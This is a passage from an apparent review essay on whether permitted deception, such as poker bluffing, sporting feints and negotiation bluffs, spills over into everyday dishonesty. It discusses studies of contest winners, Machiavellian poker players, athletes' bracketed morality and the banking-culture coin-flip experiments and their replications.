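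The result suggests that the rewards in the first task matter, as well as the number of repetitions. Van Bockstaele and colleagues' students gained nothing from the hundreds of lies they told, so they had no opportunity to learn that lying succeeds. Poker players can learn this, although they can also learn that bluffs fail when they become too frequent.

### Winning and then cheating

Poker players also win and lose, and either might affect honesty even without deception. Schurr and Ritov (2016), in *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior*, reported that people who had beaten someone in a contest were more likely to steal money in an unrelated task. Pairs of students in Israel competed on a test of visual perception, and each winner received a pair of earbuds. The students then rolled two dice under a cup, looked through a hole in it and took one shekel per spot from a packet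 of 12. Whatever they left went to someone else in the room.

Honest students would have taken 7 shekels on average. The winners took 8.75, the losers took no more than chance would predict, and a control group of 23 students who only rolled the dice took 7.13. Students seemed to take more only after beating another person. In another of the experiments, students who knew they had won by chance claimed only about six shekels, according to Pacific Standard's *Winners Become Cheaters*. Schurr and Ritov suggest that beating someone makes people feel entitled to more.

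The average of six shekels shows how imprecise these averages are. People have no financial reason to claim less than they rolled, so an average one shekel below the 7 expected from honest claims was probably due to unlucky rolls. In a group of 23 honest people, the average would differ from 7 by a shekel or more about one time in twenty. The gap between the winners and the control group was only 1.62 shekels.

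Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, identified a more basic problem, which is that Schurr and Ritov had not randomly assigned students to the control group. That group came from a separate study. Winners and losers were randomly assigned, but comparing them can't show whether winning increased cheating or losing reduced it. Schurr and Ritov also measured entitlement in a separate survey and did not test whether it led to cheating.

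Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 259 students in Britain, whom they randomly assigned to win, lose or do the perception test without a competitor. To control the outcome without lying, they paired each competitor with one of two accomplices, one who deliberately scored zero and one who scored perfectly. The students then rolled two dice and took 25 pence per spot, so honest claims would average 175 pence. Winners took 213 pence on average, losers 204 and the control group 203, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.58).

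The researchers ran a second experiment online with 275 students, who flipped their own coins ten times and reported the number of heads. One student in 20 received £5 in vouchers for each reported head. Participants in the first control group had had no partner who would lose money if they cheated, so the researchers added a control group with such a partner. Again, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.16).

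The table converts the results to Gerlach and colleagues' standardised report, which is 0% for an honest group.

| Experiment | Winners | Losers | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schurr and Ritov, dice | 35% | Below 0% | 3% |
| Colman and colleagues, dice | 30% | 23% | 22% |
| Colman and colleagues, coins | 15% | 14% | 18% with a partner, 6% without |

The Israeli winners' cheating rate of 35% was close to the 30% average for die-roll tasks in Gerlach and colleagues' meta-analysis, and to the 30% among the British winners. The Israeli control group and losers, however, showed unusually little cheating. The original gap may therefore have appeared because these comparison groups happened to be unusually honest, or unlucky with the dice.

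In the British dice experiment, winners took about 10 pence more than the control group, with a margin of error of about 20 pence. The original gap would be worth about 40 pence at the same rate, so the new result rules out an effect that large but not a smaller one. Colman and colleagues also measured how entitled, confident and lucky the students in the second experiment felt. Winning did not significantly raise any of these, and none was significantly related to cheating. Only concern about inequality was related to cheating, and only weakly (r = 0.14), with people who minded inequality less claiming slightly more heads.

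The results could depend on who participants thought would get the remaining money. Schurr and Ritov told those who rolled the dice that it would go to someone who had not played the dice game, while the British students could believe that it would go to a fellow competitor. Winners may feel freer to take money from a person who has done nothing to earn it. Colman and colleagues point out that an effect limited to such victims would apply to few everyday situations.

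If winning at cards encouraged dishonesty, successful poker players might cheat more for reasons unrelated to bluffing. The failed replications make this less likely, at least after a single contest for a pair of earbuds, but they can't rule it out for people who win large sums over many years.

### Putting the bluff first

None of these contests allowed people to bluff. Colman and colleagues' design could test bluffing if a simple card game replaced the perception test. Half the participants would play with hidden cards and could bluff, while the rest would play the same game with the cards face up. Everyone would then roll the dice in private. If bluffing raised the average claim by 10 pence, researchers would need about 710 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than in either of Colman and colleagues' experiments.

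Even a clear increase in false reports would be hard to interpret if both tasks took place in the same session. People who have just bluffed at an experimenter's invitation may assume that the dice task is another game in which misleading claims are allowed. Their false reports would then reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, which might disappear once they left the laboratory. Researchers could partly check this by asking participants afterwards whether they thought false reports were allowed.

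That misunderstanding would still be informative, because Carr's argument depends on people recognising where a game ends. If an hour of bluffing made people more likely to treat an ordinary request for information as part of the game, they could become less honest without feeling less guilty about lying or seeing themselves differently. To test whether this happens in daily life, researchers would need a second task that nobody could reasonably mistake for a game, such as the travel reimbursement form in the ideal study.

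## Correlations between deception in one setting and honesty in others

Researchers can measure how much people already deceive in one setting and how honest they are in another, instead of assigning them to deceive. This lets researchers study people who have bluffed for years. But a link between the two settings may come from a selection effect or from a trait that people had before they started bluffing. Most of the results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

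### How often a poker player should bluff

Bluffing may look like a matter of character, but its best rate is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a pot holds p and a player bets b in the last round. The opponent can fold and lose nothing more, or call, which means risking b to win the pot and the bet, p + b. If a share f of the player's bets are bluffs, the opponent's average gain from calling is:

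f(p + b) − (1 − f)b

The opponent does equally well by calling or folding when this equals zero, which gives f = b / (p + 2b). If the pot and the bet are both $100, f is one third, so a player who makes that bet with 100 strong hands should also make it with 50 weak ones. If the player bluffs less than this, the opponent can fold every time, and the player wins nothing extra with strong hands. If the player bluffs more, the opponent profits by always calling. The share falls to a quarter for a bet of half the pot and rises to 40% for a bet of twice the pot.

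The formula assumes that a called bluff always loses, that a called strong hand always wins and that the opponent plays well. Bluffing more is profitable against someone who folds too often. But Palomäki, Yan and Laakasuo (2016) point out in *Machiavelli as a poker mate* that some bluffing is necessary to win, and players face no obvious ethical or social pressure against it.

Scrupulous and unscrupulous players should therefore bluff about equally often if they play well, which makes bluffing frequency a poor guide to character. Good players' bluffing rates differ so little that a link between bluffing and honesty is hard to find among them, although they do differ in how long they have been playing.

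### Experienced players

The doctoral thesis *Healthy Individuals' Decision Making in Online Poker* (Laakasuo, 2015) draws on two surveys by Laakasuo, Palomäki and Salmela that compared players with different amounts of experience. In the first, 478 online players completed the HEXACO personality questionnaire, which measures six traits, including Honesty-Humility (sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed). The correlation between Honesty-Humility and poker experience was −0.02 (95% interval roughly −0.11 to 0.07). Even at the lower end of that interval, a player one standard deviation above average in experience would score only about a tenth of a standard deviation lower on the trait.

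Experience did correlate with lower emotionality (−0.18), a trait that includes fearfulness and anxiety, but veterans did not describe themselves as less honest than novices did. Years of play could have made people calmer in general, through emotional adaptation. The researchers instead suggest a selection effect, in which calm people are better able to become successful and experienced players.

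The second survey measured social value orientation, which is how much weight people give to their own gains compared with other people's. Among 417 players, its correlation with experience was 0.03. Laakasuo also found no link between experience and problems with self-control or social alienation. Players who had these problems or were more selfish tended to score higher on measures of problem gambling. Researchers who compared problem gamblers with other people might therefore find the gamblers more selfish and wrongly attribute this to bluffing.

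The surveys have several weaknesses as evidence on spillover. People who have grown comfortable misleading others may still describe themselves as sincere, or may lie on the questionnaire. Everyone in the surveys played poker, so if the first few months of bluffing did all the harm, novices and veterans would look equally honest. The researchers also questioned each player only once. If poker made people a little less honest but the least honest players tended to quit, the remaining veterans could look as honest as beginners.

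### Machiavellian players

Palomäki and colleagues tested whether people who manipulate others in daily life also bluff more in poker. They recruited 490 players from online poker forums and measured their Machiavellianism, a trait marked by distrust, manipulation and desire for control and status. The players watched four animated hands of Texas Hold'em. Each hand left the player with one opponent, about $300 in the pot, and cards so weak that betting would normally make sense only as a bluff. The players chose whether to bet and how much, without staking their own money, then said whether they had been bluffing.

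On average, players bluffed on 45% of these weak hands and bet $202 when they did. According to the formula, bluffs should make up about 29% of all bets that size, including those on strong hands. The two percentages are compatible because they are shares of different totals.

Players who scored higher on Machiavellianism did not bluff significantly more often, but their bluffs were larger. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about $8 more per bluff, after adjusting for age, gender, education and income (p = 0.041). Amorality, the part of the trait closest to everyday dishonesty, includes a willingness to act unethically to succeed. It predicted neither the frequency nor the size of bluffs. Desire for control predicted how often people bluffed, and distrust of others predicted how much they bet.

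The players also rated their feelings about losing to a slow play, in which an opponent with a strong hand bets weakly to lure them in. They mostly disagreed that it made them feel angry or exploited, or that the opponent was playing dirty, with an average rating of 2.48 out of 7. This fits Carr's view that players accept deception as part of the game. Machiavellian players minded more, and here amorality, the willingness to act unethically, did predict greater resentment.

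Palomäki and colleagues conclude that their results illustrate a conceptual link between ethical and unethical deception, because Machiavellianism plays a part in both. They cite earlier research in which highly Machiavellian people reported telling more lies and were more likely to cheat when unlikely to get caught.

A trait that leads people to deceive in both settings could produce this correlation without any spillover. For example, someone who enjoys controlling others might lie to friends at 16, then take up poker at 20 and make large bluffs. The trait came before the poker and could explain both the lies and the bluffs. If it does, giving up poker would not make that person more truthful.

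Machiavellianism, the shared trait, would also produce only a tiny correlation between bluffing and lying. Its correlation with bluff size was about 0.14 before adjustment. If it correlated at 0.30 with everyday lying and nothing else connected the two behaviours, bluff size and lying would correlate at about 0.04 (0.14 × 0.30). A study would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

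### Athletes on and off the field

Research on sport has compared how the same people think and behave inside and outside a game. In *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life*, Bredemeier and Shields (1984) gave 120 high school and college basketball players, swimmers and non-athletes moral dilemmas, some about sport and some about everyday life. People tended to give more weight to their own interests when reasoning about sport. Bredemeier and Shields called this "game reasoning", and used the term "bracketed morality" for the way people seem to set ordinary morality aside during a contest.

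*Bracketed morality in adolescent football players* (Kavussanu and Ring, 2021) describes research by Bredemeier with children aged 10 to 13, in which only the older children reasoned more selfishly about sport than about daily life. Children may therefore have to learn to apply separate standards to games.

In 1986, Bredemeier and Shields reported that college basketball players reasoned less maturely than non-athletes about both everyday and sporting dilemmas. High school basketball players and college swimmers showed no such difference. Years of competitive basketball may have affected how the college players thought about daily life. But few high school players go on to play in college, and those who do may have reasoned differently from the start.

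People's answers to dilemmas may also differ from their behaviour. Kavussanu, Boardley and colleagues therefore asked university athletes how they behaved in sport and at university, in two studies of 331 and 372 people (*Bracketed Morality Revisited*, 2013). The athletes reported treating opponents worse than they treated other students, and helping teammates more. Yet in most cases, their reported behaviour in sport correlated highly with their reported behaviour at university.

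These two findings are compatible. Suppose three athletes rate their bad behaviour on a five-point scale as 1, 2 and 3 at university and 2, 3 and 4 towards opponents. All three behave worse on the field, but the correlation is perfect. The gap supports Carr's claim that people change their standards when they enter a game, while the correlation shows that they start from different levels, so those who behave worst in the game also tend to behave worst outside it.

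Either spillover or temperament could produce that correlation. The athletes also answered similar questions about both settings, and some people admit to more bad behaviour than others. That difference would raise the correlation even if the athletes' conduct in one setting were unrelated to their conduct in the other.

Kavussanu and Ring surveyed secondary-school footballers in two studies, one of 190 boys and the other of 602 boys and girls. In the second study, boys of 12 reported treating opponents better than classmates, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Boys of 15 reported treating opponents worse than classmates by 0.14 points, and boys of 18 by 0.44 points. Girls reported treating opponents worse by 0.16 points at every age.

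The gap between boys' behaviour on the field and at school was wider among older boys. This counts against complete spillover, which should make behaviour worsen equally in both places, but partial spillover remains possible. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared boys of different ages and did not follow the same boys as they grew up.

The footballers were also more willing to excuse bad behaviour in sport than at school. This difference in moral disengagement statistically accounted for 0.03 of the 0.13-point average gap in how they treated opponents and classmates. Kavussanu and Stanger (2017), in *Moral behavior in sport*, note that people may make excuses after behaving badly as well as before, so the direction of cause is uncertain. They also suggest that the gap may partly reflect a general tendency to favour one's own group, an explanation that would not apply to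 poker players, who have no team.

Standards can also change within a sport. In *Moral functioning across training and competition in sport* (van de Pol, Kavussanu and Claessens, 2018), 137 adolescent athletes reported more antisocial behaviour in competition than in training. This suggests that the difference comes from competing rather than from the sport itself.

Most of the behaviour in this research is unlike bluffing. The questionnaires ask about acts such as trying to injure an opponent or criticising a teammate, which need not involve deception. Some deception in sport also breaks the rules. Kavussanu and Stanger mention the rugby player Tom Williams, who faked a blood injury so that his team could make an otherwise illegal substitution. The closest sporting equivalent to a bluff is a feint, such as pretending to pass left and then running right. To test for spillover from permitted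 deception, researchers would have to check whether players who feint more are less honest off the field.

### How consistent honesty is

A link between bluffing and everyday lying is more plausible if people who are dishonest in one setting tend to be dishonest in others. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues note that researchers have long questioned whether people behave consistently, especially when the behaviour is unethical. The classic evidence against consistency comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928) by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May. They gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in schoolwork, games and other settings, and used hidden checks to see what each child did.

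Hartshorne and May found that a child's behaviour on one honesty test poorly predicted their behaviour on another, though the link was stronger when the situations were similar. They concluded that honesty is a collection of habits tied to particular situations rather than a single trait.

Later psychologists objected that one test is too unreliable to reveal a trait. If any two tests of honesty correlated at only 0.20, people's average scores on ten tests would still correlate at about 0.71 with their averages on ten others. People can therefore have a fairly stable general level of honesty even if one lie only weakly predicts the next. But the sponsor who wants to know whether a poker player will pad one taxi claim has to rely on the 0.20 correlation.

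Private tasks such as coin flips make consistency even harder to detect. Suppose 30% of people always claim to have won and the other 70% always report honestly. Half of the honest people win any given flip and so give the same report as the liars. The correlation between two reports by the same person would be only about 0.23, even though everyone is perfectly consistent.

### Fare-dodging, school and pointless rules

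Even so, several studies have found links between cheating in the laboratory and misconduct outside it. In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016) studied fare-dodging. They recruited passengers getting off public transport in a large French city, asked them about fare-dodging, and checked at the end of the experiment whether they could show a valid ticket. Dishonesty in the laboratory tasks correlated with dishonesty on public transport.

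The study also found that fare-dodgers who had just been fined were more honest in the laboratory than other fare-dodgers, except when the researchers gave the task a context. This looks more like carry-over than anything in the poker surveys, because a recent event in one setting went with different behaviour in another, though the change was towards honesty. The fine may have reminded people of their standards or made them worry about another check. People willing to join a study just after being fined may also have been unusually cooperative.

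Cohn and Maréchal (2018), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, gave middle and high school students a widely used cheating task. The University of Michigan's *'Harmless' cheating in the lab linked to misbehavior in real life* reports that 162 students took part. Those who cheated were more likely to disrupt lessons, miss homework and be absent. None of these necessarily involves lying, so the task may have measured a general readiness to break rules.

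*Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* (Gross and De Dreu, 2020) lists other studies that linked die-roll reports to unexplained absence from work, keeping undeserved pay and diluting milk for sale. Gross and De Dreu also directly tested people's readiness to follow rules. In their first experiment, 65 people placed 30 balls in either a blue bucket, which paid 5 cents per ball, or a yellow one, which paid 10 cents. The instructions said the rule was to use the blue bucket, but gave no reason for it and set no penalty for breaking it.

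About eight days later, the same people privately rolled a die six times and reported the results. Those who had followed the bucket rule more closely reported lower numbers (r = −0.29). With 65 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to −0.05, so the link could be substantial or very weak.

If dishonest acts go together because some people follow rules more readily than others, that trait should not connect dishonesty to bluffing, which is permitted. A committed rule-follower could bluff and still claim the correct fare. Machiavellianism could connect the two, because someone who enjoys manipulating people may do so whether or not the rules allow it. The studies of fares and schools compare one kind of rule-breaking with another, so they can't show how permitted deception relates to either.

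The strength of such links may also depend on how tempting each setting is. Markowitz and Levine (2021), in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, argue that the effects of personality and situation may not simply add together. A person strongly inclined to cheat may behave like everyone else when there is nothing to gain, which would weaken the correlation between behaviour in that setting and in a more tempting one.

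### Lying and cheating

People may also be consistent in one kind of dishonesty but not another. *Disentangling Dishonesty* reports experiments in which people typed an awkward string of letters and numbers as many times as they could. Some pasted the string instead, which the researcher classed as cheating. Others typed it but overstated their score, which the researcher classed as lying. In a pilot study, people rated the two as about equally unethical.

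In one experiment, 278 people had the chance both to cheat and to lie. About 17% only cheated, another 17% only lied, and five people did both. If cheating and lying were unrelated, about nine or ten people would have done both by chance, so there was no sign that cheats were more likely to lie.

The small overlap does not prove that people specialise, though. Someone who had already pasted 15 strings had less reason to exaggerate the total. Some apparent liars may just have made mistakes, since 28% of participants reported fewer strings than they had typed.

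A second experiment, with 581 people, tested whether dishonest people seek out another chance to be dishonest. After a first round in which some could lie and others could cheat, participants chose between a second round, which paid 4 cents per string, and a questionnaire, which paid 30 cents. Among those who had been able to cheat, 70% of the cheaters and 20% of the honest participants chose the second round. Among those who had been able to lie, 23% of the liars and 15% of the honest participants chose it, a difference that was not significant.

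Cheats had inflated their scores by more than liars had, so many of them could expect to earn more from another round. But even 55% of the cheats who had pasted fewer than eight strings, and so gained less than 30 cents by cheating, chose to continue. A selection effect can arise in this way, when people who have found a way to cheat return to the setting that allows it. Bluffing is more like the lying in this experiment than the cheating, and most of the liars did not return.

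*Disentangling Dishonesty* also cites surveys of students that fit this pattern. More than 60% of those who had paid someone to write a paper had done so more than once. Most of those who had faked an illness to avoid an assignment said they had not used the same lie again.

*Cheaters, Liars, or Both?* also describes different ways that people cheated in a private lottery, such as a coin toss. Some did not run the lottery, some ran it and lied about the result, and others repeated it until they got a result they liked. The poker player could similarly pad the taxi claim by inventing a fare without checking the receipt, changing a known figure or submitting the most expensive of several receipts. A bluff is most like changing a known figure, because the player knows the true cards and misrepresents them. A study that tested for spillover using only one form of cheating could miss an effect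 on another.

### People who lie often in daily life

Diary studies record lies that people tell outside the laboratory. In a 1996 study by the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues, college students and other adults wrote down their lies for a week. The students recorded about two a day and the other adults about one.

Later research by Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and colleagues found that these averages hide large differences between people. Most people reported few lies, while a small group of prolific liars told a large share of the total. When the researchers collected daily reports for about three months, most participants remained infrequent liars, although some people had occasional days when they lied much more than usual.

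How often people lie therefore seems to be fairly stable over a few months, but this may be because of their circumstances rather than their character. A salesperson may lie every day because the job rewards it, and stop after changing jobs. To study spillover, researchers would have to count lies at work separately from lies at home, and have people start their diaries before they took the job.

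A diary also depends on people noticing their own lies. If emotional adaptation makes lying feel ordinary with practice, a frequent liar may stop recording small falsehoods that a beginner would write down. The number of recorded lies could then fall while the real number rose.

### What consistency implies for spillover

If honesty consists largely of separate habits, as Hartshorne and May thought, years of bluffing need not change how a player fills in an expense claim. Low consistency in honesty across settings therefore makes spillover less likely, but it does not rule it out, because correlations describe differences between people and spillover is a change within a person.

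For example, suppose several employees overclaim by between $0 and $10 on a taxi fare. They take up poker, all learn to bluff at about the rate the formula recommends, and a year later each overclaims by $5 more than before. Poker has made all of them less honest, but their bluffing rates would not predict who overclaims most, because they all bluff about equally often.

Moderate consistency across settings can produce a selection effect that looks like spillover. Suppose willingness to bluff and willingness to overclaim correlate at 0.30 among people who have never played poker. If those who take up the game are one standard deviation more willing to bluff than those who don't, they will on average be 0.30 standard deviations more willing to overclaim before they play their first hand.

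A baseline test and a comparison group, as in the ideal study, would reduce this problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in Honesty-Humility, researchers would need about 940 new players and as many non-players, assuming scores a year apart correlate at 0.70. The players would still have chosen to play, so something else that happened to them during the year could explain the change.

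## Experiments with bankers, negotiators and other professionals

Experiments with working professionals avoid some of the selection effects that complicate surveys of players and athletes. Researchers randomly split a group in half, remind one half of their jobs and the other half of their private lives, then give everyone the same chance to lie for money. Both halves have similar work histories, so a difference in honesty should come from the reminder or from chance.

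### Coin flips at an international bank

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2014 as *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tested 128 employees of a large international bank. The employees had worked in banking for an average of 11.5 years. About half were private bankers, asset managers, traders or investment managers, and the rest worked in support units such as human resources. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as what their function at the bank was. The control group answered seven questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched.

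Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew in advance which side would win on each toss, and each win was worth about $20. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid people only if their total at least matched that of a randomly chosen participant in a pilot study.

The control group reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest people. The group reminded of their work reported 58.2% (p = 0.033 for the difference), which implies that they claimed about 16% of their losing tosses as wins. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of this group cheated, which is higher than 16% because many of the cheats seem to have changed only some of their results.

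The researchers tested several explanations. Employees reminded of their work were no keener than the others to be the best at what they did. In a separate experiment with 142 people from the industry, the reminder did not make them expect more cheating from other bankers. But the reminded employees agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success, and the more strongly people agreed, the more wins they tended to report (a correlation of 0.24). Cohn and colleagues suggest that the reminder may have increased dishonesty by bringing materialistic values to mind.

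They also ran the experiment with 133 employees from other industries. Those reminded of their jobs reported 55.8% wins and the control group 59.8%. To check whether merely thinking about banking and money encourages cheating, they tested another 222 participants, all students, and asked some of them questions about banks. Those students reported 56.4% wins and the others 57.9%. Neither difference was significant. The researchers concluded that the prevailing culture in banking weakens the norm of honesty.

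### An unusually honest control group

Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, points out that the bankers in the control group were the only honest group in the three experiments. The reminded bankers, at 58.2%, cheated about as much as students and other employees who had not thought about banking or work. This could mean that bankers are more honest than other people until they think about their jobs, or that the questions about leisure made them more honest. Collins believes neither and thinks the result is noise.

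The neuroscientist Benedetto De Martino also found the control group surprising. He told Nature's news service that people in control groups normally cheat a little (Scientific American republished the article as *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*). Schurr and Ritov's study of contest winners had a similar weakness.

The original estimate was also imprecise. The reminder raised reported wins by 6.6 percentage points, but with groups of 67 and 61 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 12.9 points. Cohn and colleagues also tested 80 employees of other banks. According to the University of Zurich's summary, this group's results did not differ statistically from those of the main sample, but a group that small was unlikely to reveal any but a very large difference.

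### The same test in other banks

In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with employees of two commercial banks, one in the Asia Pacific and one in the Middle East. They also tested three groups of non-bankers. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Sample | People | Wins reported after job reminder | Wins reported by control group | Difference in points |
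|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers, Cohn and colleagues | 128 | 58.2% | 51.6% | +6.6 |
| Bankers, Asia Pacific | 620 | 54.0% | 53.0% | +1.0 |
| Bankers, Middle East | 148 | 56.9% | 54.9% | +2.0 |
| Other employees, Cohn and colleagues | 133 | 55.8% | 59.8% | −4.0 |
| Other employees, Asia Pacific | 242 | 58.5% | 54.8% | +3.7 |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 67 | 50.3% | 51.1% | −0.8 |
| Financial regulators, Europe | 205 | 52.2% | 52.6% | −0.4 |

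None of the differences in the new samples was significant. In the Asia Pacific region, the increase after the reminder was larger among other employees than among bankers, the opposite of the original contrast. The link with materialism did not reappear either, since neither group of bankers became significantly more materialistic after the reminder.

The 95% interval for the Asia Pacific bank runs from about −1.7 to 3.7 points, which excludes the original estimate of 6.6. The Middle Eastern interval, from about −3.7 to 7.7, includes it. The original interval also includes small effects, and the gap between the original and Asia Pacific estimates is about 5.6 points, with a margin of error of nearly 7. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than the headlines suggested.

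The differences among bankers all point in the same direction. *Dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, reports a significant effect (p = 0.008) when all 976 bankers are pooled, including the 80 that Cohn and colleagues added. The pooled effect was roughly 2 percentage points, only about a third as large as the original one, and the calculation includes the data that first suggested the effect. The two new samples together fell short of significance (p = 0.082), even in a one-sided test for increased cheating. Researchers would need about 1,200 bankers in each group to detect a 2-point effect reliably.

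### The dispute over why the results differ

Cohn and colleagues replied in *Nature* that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let their staff take part in the new study. In an Associated Press report on the exchange, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, Ritter (2019) adds that the bank in the original study had been involved in several prominent legal disputes over its business practices. It also did trading and investment banking, while the new samples came from commercial banks.

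The recruitment record supports their point about participation. Rahwan approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. A lawyer who helped with recruitment said firms worried the survey might expose weaknesses in their culture. Few employees at the two participating banks took part. Rahwan's *Reporting Summary* (2019) estimates that about 16% of staff at the Asia Pacific bank and 6% at the Middle Eastern one completed the survey. Employees who cheat at work may have been especially wary of an academic survey about "norms and attitudes".

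About 30% of the Asia Pacific bankers said they knew of research on banking culture that used a similar survey. This doesn't seem to explain the small effect, because the reminder made no significant difference to bankers whether or not they knew of such research.

The evidence that the reminder worked is weaker in the Middle East. To check whether people had their jobs in mind, both teams asked them to complete word fragments, some of which could form banking terms. The reminder raised the share of banking words from 26% to 36% in the original study and also had an effect in the Asia Pacific sample, but it had no significant effect in the Middle East. Most of the reminded employees there completed one fragment as "clock", and only two completed it as "stock". Many people also turned the fragment meant for "broker" into "cooker", a local word for a stove. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that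 the problem was the word test rather than the reminder.

Other differences in procedure probably mattered less. Each win in the new bank studies was worth about $14 instead of $20, but in an online experiment in Rahwan's thesis, multiplying the reward by 500 raised reported wins by less than 5%. Participants in the original study were told that it concerned life and satisfaction, while the description of the new one mentioned norms and attitudes. When Rahwan and colleagues compared these two kinds of description among 624 American online workers, reported wins did not differ significantly (58.4% and 59.9%).

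If selective participation explains the difference, the original result applies to banks with a troubled culture rather than to bankers in general. The University of Zurich's summary similarly cautions that the study can't establish whether the whole industry has a culture that promotes dishonesty. Collins finds the objection frustrating because the publicity around a small study then protects it from replication. Cohn and colleagues may be right about their bank, but the best estimate for bankers elsewhere is an effect of a point or two, and possibly none.

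### What a reminder measures

Reminding people of a role tests whether that role carries its own norm. The idea comes from identity economics, which holds that people have several identities, each with its own standards, and follow those of whichever identity is most prominent at the time. According to the Scientific American article, Maréchal and colleagues had earlier found that prison inmates cheated more in a coin-tossing game when reminded of their criminal past.

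This design cannot detect a lasting change of character. Suppose ten years in banking made every employee misreport an extra 10% of losing tosses, at work and at home. The control group would misreport the extra 10% too, so the difference between the groups would be zero.

The control groups show little sign of spillover from banking to everyday dishonesty. Cohn and colleagues' control group had spent an average of 12 years in banking and still reported wins at close to the honest rate. In the Asia Pacific region, bankers in the control group claimed wins on 53.0% of tosses and other employees on 54.8%, a difference that was not significant. In the Middle East, the figures were 54.9% for bankers and 51.1% for financial regulators, which was also not a significant difference, though the regulators were earning money for charity instead of themselves. Selection effects could hide a real change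 in these comparisons.

Rahwan and colleagues also report a possible effect among people who had left banking. Of the 242 other employees in the Asia Pacific region, 38 had once worked in banking. Among these 38, those reminded of their current job reported more wins than those who were not (p = 0.040). The researchers say the result might raise a question about how long people keep the norms of a former occupation, but that 38 people are too few for a firm conclusion. It is also unclear why questions about a new job would revive the norms of an old one.

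The role explanation still allows limited spillover. The coin flips had nothing to do with banking, so if the reminder did increase cheating, employees applied a norm from work to a task outside it. For the poker player, it would then matter whether an expense claim is a reminder of the game. A claim sent to a poker sponsor for a taxi home from a tournament may be one, while a tax return filled in at home months later may not. If the norms are tied to the role, the player would stay honest in private life but might still cheat the sponsor.

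Banking also differs from poker because its rules do not permit deception. Cohn and colleagues describe a banking culture whose informal norms tolerate dishonesty. Poker players can bluff constantly without learning that anyone tolerates false claims made for money.

A few questions are also a weak substitute for a working day. Collins notes that bankers spend months among colleagues whose behaviour they can see, so the failure of a short reminder does not show that the workplace has no influence. In the Asia Pacific bank, the chief executive sent the invitation to take part, which could have reminded employees in both groups of their jobs and made any effect of the extra questions harder to detect.

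### Jobs that may encourage honesty

Thinking about work could also make people more honest. In *Bad bankers no more?*, Huber and Huber (2020) had 415 financial professionals choose between reporting a true number and a false one, when telling the truth cost them money. Some read instructions set in a financial context, while others read neutral or abstract ones. The professionals were more honest in the financial context, but the wording made no such difference among 270 students. Concern for reputation seemed to play a major part.

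This is the opposite of Cohn and colleagues' result, but the experiments differed in design. Cohn and colleagues reminded people of their occupation and then gave them a task unrelated to work, while the other experiment made the decision itself look like part of the job. A financial professional may have learned that a false figure in a client's report can end a career, and that nobody at the bank cares whether they lie about a coin toss. If so, their honesty would depend on how closely a situation resembles those in which their occupation punishes lying.

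Science might be expected to have stronger norms of truthfulness than most occupations. In *Do Scientists Tell the Truth?*, Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2021) asked more than 1,300 scientists to toss a coin four times and paid them €5 for each tail they reported. Beforehand, some answered questions about their work, such as where they last attended a conference, and others about their private lives, such as where they last went on holiday.

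In the first experiment, with 437 mostly European and North American marine scientists, fewer people over-reported tails after thinking about work. The second experiment included 864 scientists from many disciplines, and the results varied by region. North Americans again over-reported less after the questions about work, but Southern Europeans over-reported more. Scientists from Northern and Eastern Europe showed no clear sign of lying even without those questions, so the questions had little room to make them more honest.

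Norms may differ between countries, as Drupp and colleagues suggest, but dividing a sample into regions also makes a chance pattern more likely. The two groups' questions were also not perfectly matched. One group gave the year they started their doctorate where the other gave the year of their first kiss, so a difference between the groups could come from mood as well as from professional norms.

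Leavitt and colleagues (2012) studied people with two occupations and found that they judged the same matter differently depending on which occupation they had in mind. Since each person belonged to both occupations, a different choice of career cannot explain the difference. This supports Carr's claim that people can switch standards, although people who judge an act differently do not necessarily lie more.

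### Where negotiators draw the line

Negotiators are closer to poker players than bankers are, because some deception is an accepted part of their work. Research by Lewicki and Robinson on the ethics of bargaining tactics indicates that people widely tolerate bluffing about one's limit but do not tolerate false statements of fact. If someone selling a car would accept $9,000, telling the buyer "I can't go below $10,000" is a bluff about the limit. Claiming that the car has never been in an accident, when it has, is a false statement of fact.

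A bluff about limits and a lie about accidents mislead the same person for the same purpose, so negotiators who accept only the bluff are not treating everything said in a negotiation as a move in a game. They accept less deception than Carr's comparison of business with poker allows. Researchers could look for early signs of spillover in this distinction. If bluffing about limits weakened honesty in general, experienced negotiators should become more willing to lie about accidents well before they start to cheat on their taxes.

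Ratings of negotiation tactics measure what people find acceptable in a negotiation, not how they behave elsewhere, so they can't show whether deception spills over into everyday dishonesty. An increase in bluffing after a negotiation course couldn't show this either, because bluffing is also behaviour within a negotiation.

A better test could build on the bankers' experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to practise bargaining either with hidden limits, so that bluffing can help, or with limits that both sides can see. Weeks later, half of each group would answer questions about bargaining and half about leisure, and everyone would toss coins for money.

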